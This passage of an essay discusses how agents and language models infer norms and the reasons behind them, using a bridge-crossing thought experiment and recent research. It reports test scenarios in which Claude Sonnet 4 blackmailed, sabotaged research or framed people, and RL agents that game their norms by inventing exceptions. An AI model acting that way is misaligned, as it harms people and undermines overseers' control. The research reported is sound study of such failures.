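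A penalty alone teaches very little. Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learning programs, one for each norm, for a million steps. One version reached all its goals when there were no penalties for violations or collisions. With the penalties, it reached 10.7 per cent of them, and its joint success rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. It spent more than half its steps waiting, which is a safe policy for a program that hasn't learned which actions lose points.

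Further training on 33 norms modestly improved a small language model's performance on the other 17. Its joint success rose from zero to 13.7 per cent when the training covered both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions. Training on judgement alone raised its accuracy at judging single moves from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but left its joint success at zero. Even after training, the models' beliefs hardly changed in response to how others behaved or whom the community punished.

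NormGym leaves out the newcomer's main difficulty, which is telling norms from dangers. Its norms never change, and it includes no dangers that look like norms. Agents can break a norm but can't walk through a wall, so the test distinguishes what is forbidden from what is impossible. Stepping on a rotten plank fits neither category, because it is possible and is dangerous whether or not anyone objects. A harder version might include a slippery floor that everyone avoids, where an agent loses 20 points but no red cross appears. Halfway through, either the floor would dry or the community would drop its norm, and the model would have to work out which restriction had ended.

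### Scolding on the old bridge and the new one

Outside NormGym, people also rebuke those who are merely reckless, as when a parent shouts at a child for running on ice. A rebuke at the old bridge could therefore come from a norm or from concern for the walker.

A scolding is more informative when there is no danger. Suppose villagers with an act norm scold someone on the bridge 80 per cent of the time. Villagers without any norm scold a walker 40 per cent of the time when they think the planks are rotten, and 2 per cent of the time when they know the planks are sound. Before each observation, the newcomer considers the two explanations equally likely.

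| What she observes | Chance under an act norm | Chance without a norm | Probability of an act norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scolding on the old bridge | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A scolding on the new bridge, from someone who knows it is sound | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Silence on the new bridge | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Silence on the new bridge, where villagers rarely complain openly | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

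The scolder's beliefs about the bridge matter as much as its condition. If there is an even chance that he hasn't heard about the rebuilding, the probability of an act norm after a scolding on the new bridge falls from 0.98 to 0.79. The newcomer could ask him whether he knows about the new oak planks. If he does and is still angry, his anger is unlikely to come from fear for the walker's safety.

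She can also find out how often the villagers scold people for recklessness. Suppose a man climbs onto his own wet roof, where a fall would hurt only him. If his neighbours shout at him as readily as they shout at someone on the old bridge, the shouting at the bridge is hardly evidence of a special rule about bridges. The villagers may have a general norm against foolish risks, but it would stop applying to the bridge once the carpenters had finished.

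When sanctions are often hidden, as in the last row of the table, silence is only weak evidence that there is no norm. Villagers may say nothing to the person on the bridge, then gossip about her or leave her out of the next wedding. If they complain openly only 10 per cent of the time, their silence barely lowers the probability of a norm. An open rebuke is still good evidence of one, and would raise the probability to 0.83 with the other figures unchanged.

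Norms that everybody follows produce no rebukes, so Li and colleagues included a rule-breaker in every learning period. In the earlier example, people crossed the old bridge on about one in 3,000 trips, so the newcomer might wait years to see anyone scolded and would learn sooner by asking for a reason.

### Preferences with reasons attached

A stated reason can settle what many examples leave open. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns from a person's choices between two attempts at a task. The person always prefers the attempt in which the robot picks up a large red box rather than a small blue one. These choices don't show whether size or colour matters to the person. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the robot learns that size matters.

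Their program represents each attempt as a list of numbers, called a vector. It also turns the reason into a vector, using a language model, and splits the attempt into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder. If φ is the attempt and ψ is the reason, the part along the reason is

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ.

Training then makes this part account for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rest to add the same amount to the reward of both attempts. In a simplified example with one number for size and one for redness, the large red box is (1, 1) and the small blue one is (0, 0). The reason "it is larger" points along (1, 0), so the program should base the difference in reward only on size, not redness.

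Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms and cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, but in the test they swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward favoured the right attempt when a program learned two tasks together. Guessing would pick the right attempt half the time.

| Task after the colour swap | Without reasons | With reasons, stricter version |
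|---|---|---|
| Picking up, from measurements of the scene | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing, from measurements of the scene | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Picking up, from images | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Pushing, from images | 67.3% | 98.7% |

With images and no reasons, the program did much worse than guessing on the first task, because it kept relying on colour. Reasons helped less when it learned four tasks from measurements. Accuracy rose from 70.7 to 77.3 per cent at picking up, but fell from 90.7 to 86.0 per cent at pulling. The larger cube was red in two of those tasks and blue in the other two, so the examples already gave some evidence that colour didn't matter.

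How the program used the reasons also mattered. Another method, which simply trained on them as an extra signal, reached only 62.0 per cent in the first test. The program still reached 78.3 per cent when it had reasons for only a quarter of the choices.

Hearing "because the planks are rotten" or "because the bridge belongs to the drowned" would let the newcomer distinguish between two explanations that fit every detour equally well. But Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons by computer from the same features that determined the choices, and they acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons. If a person preferred red boxes but claimed to care about size, nothing in the training examples would reveal the mismatch, and the program would learn the wrong preference from the stated reason.

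### Training language models on the reasons behind rules

AI companies have begun to give language models reasons as well as rules. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was changing the document that guides its Claude models so that they would learn why they should act in certain ways. A spokesperson argued that models need to apply broad principles to show good judgement in new situations.

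*Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this idea using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

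They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller and quite different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment than models trained on scenarios like those in the test.

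This is good evidence that explanations can help a model extend a restriction to unfamiliar situations. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reasons themselves, since the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. They also looked for signs that a model had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to behave better, which suggests they had absorbed some of it. But the models still gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

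In all these dilemmas, the right response was to keep the restriction. The results therefore don't show whether a model that has learned the reason for a rule will stop applying it when the reason no longer holds. To test that, researchers could train one model on a rule alone and another on the rule and its reason, then give both models some cases in which the danger remains and some in which it has clearly passed. The second model should relax the rule only when the danger has passed.

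OpenAI set itself a similar aim on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new version, models should follow relevant social norms by default. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

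Understanding a rule's purpose doesn't settle who may decide that the rule has lapsed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants its models to point out what people may have overlooked and leave the decision to them, including when the instructions are OpenAI's own. Before crossing the river, a model that followed this approach would tell the villagers that the planks were sound and ask whether their rule still held.

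An agent that knows the exceptions to a rule can also exploit them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a program in which a separate adviser checks each norm for reasons that can suspend it in a given context, and for further reasons that can reinstate it. Alcaraz found that such agents may learn to game their norms, which he calls norm avoidance. If the villagers lifted their ban on feast days, someone who wanted a shorter walk could keep inventing feasts. An agent that knows when a norm is suspended therefore also needs to know whether it is allowed to cause the suspension.

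### Reasons that people make up afterwards

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Some of the women on Yasawa, for example, explained their taboos on toxic fish by saying that the fish would give their babies rough skin. A newcomer who took this explanation literally might drop the taboo after seeing a smooth-skinned baby whose mother had eaten shark.

A villager who has always avoided the bridge may say "the planks are rotten" because it sounds sensible, although he would avoid it whatever the planks were made of. Suppose villagers who are only afraid give this reason 90 per cent of the time, and villagers with an act norm give it 40 per cent. If the newcomer thought fear and an act norm equally likely, hearing this reason should lower her probability of an act norm only to about 0.31.

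She can test the reason by removing it. If she shows the man the new oak and he still takes the ford the next morning, the probability of an act norm rises to about 0.79, because someone who was only afraid would now take the ford just 12 per cent of the time. His behaviour is then stronger evidence than his explanation. He may also give another reason, such as that wading is healthy. If he gives a new one each time she answers the last, his reasons are probably not what keeps him off the bridge.

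Even an invented reason can affect whether the restriction continues. If the villagers have told each other for years that they avoid the bridge because it is rotten, anyone who wants to cross can point to the oak as evidence that it isn't. Those who object will have to find another reason or admit that they object to the crossing itself. The newcomer would learn more from either answer than from the original reason.
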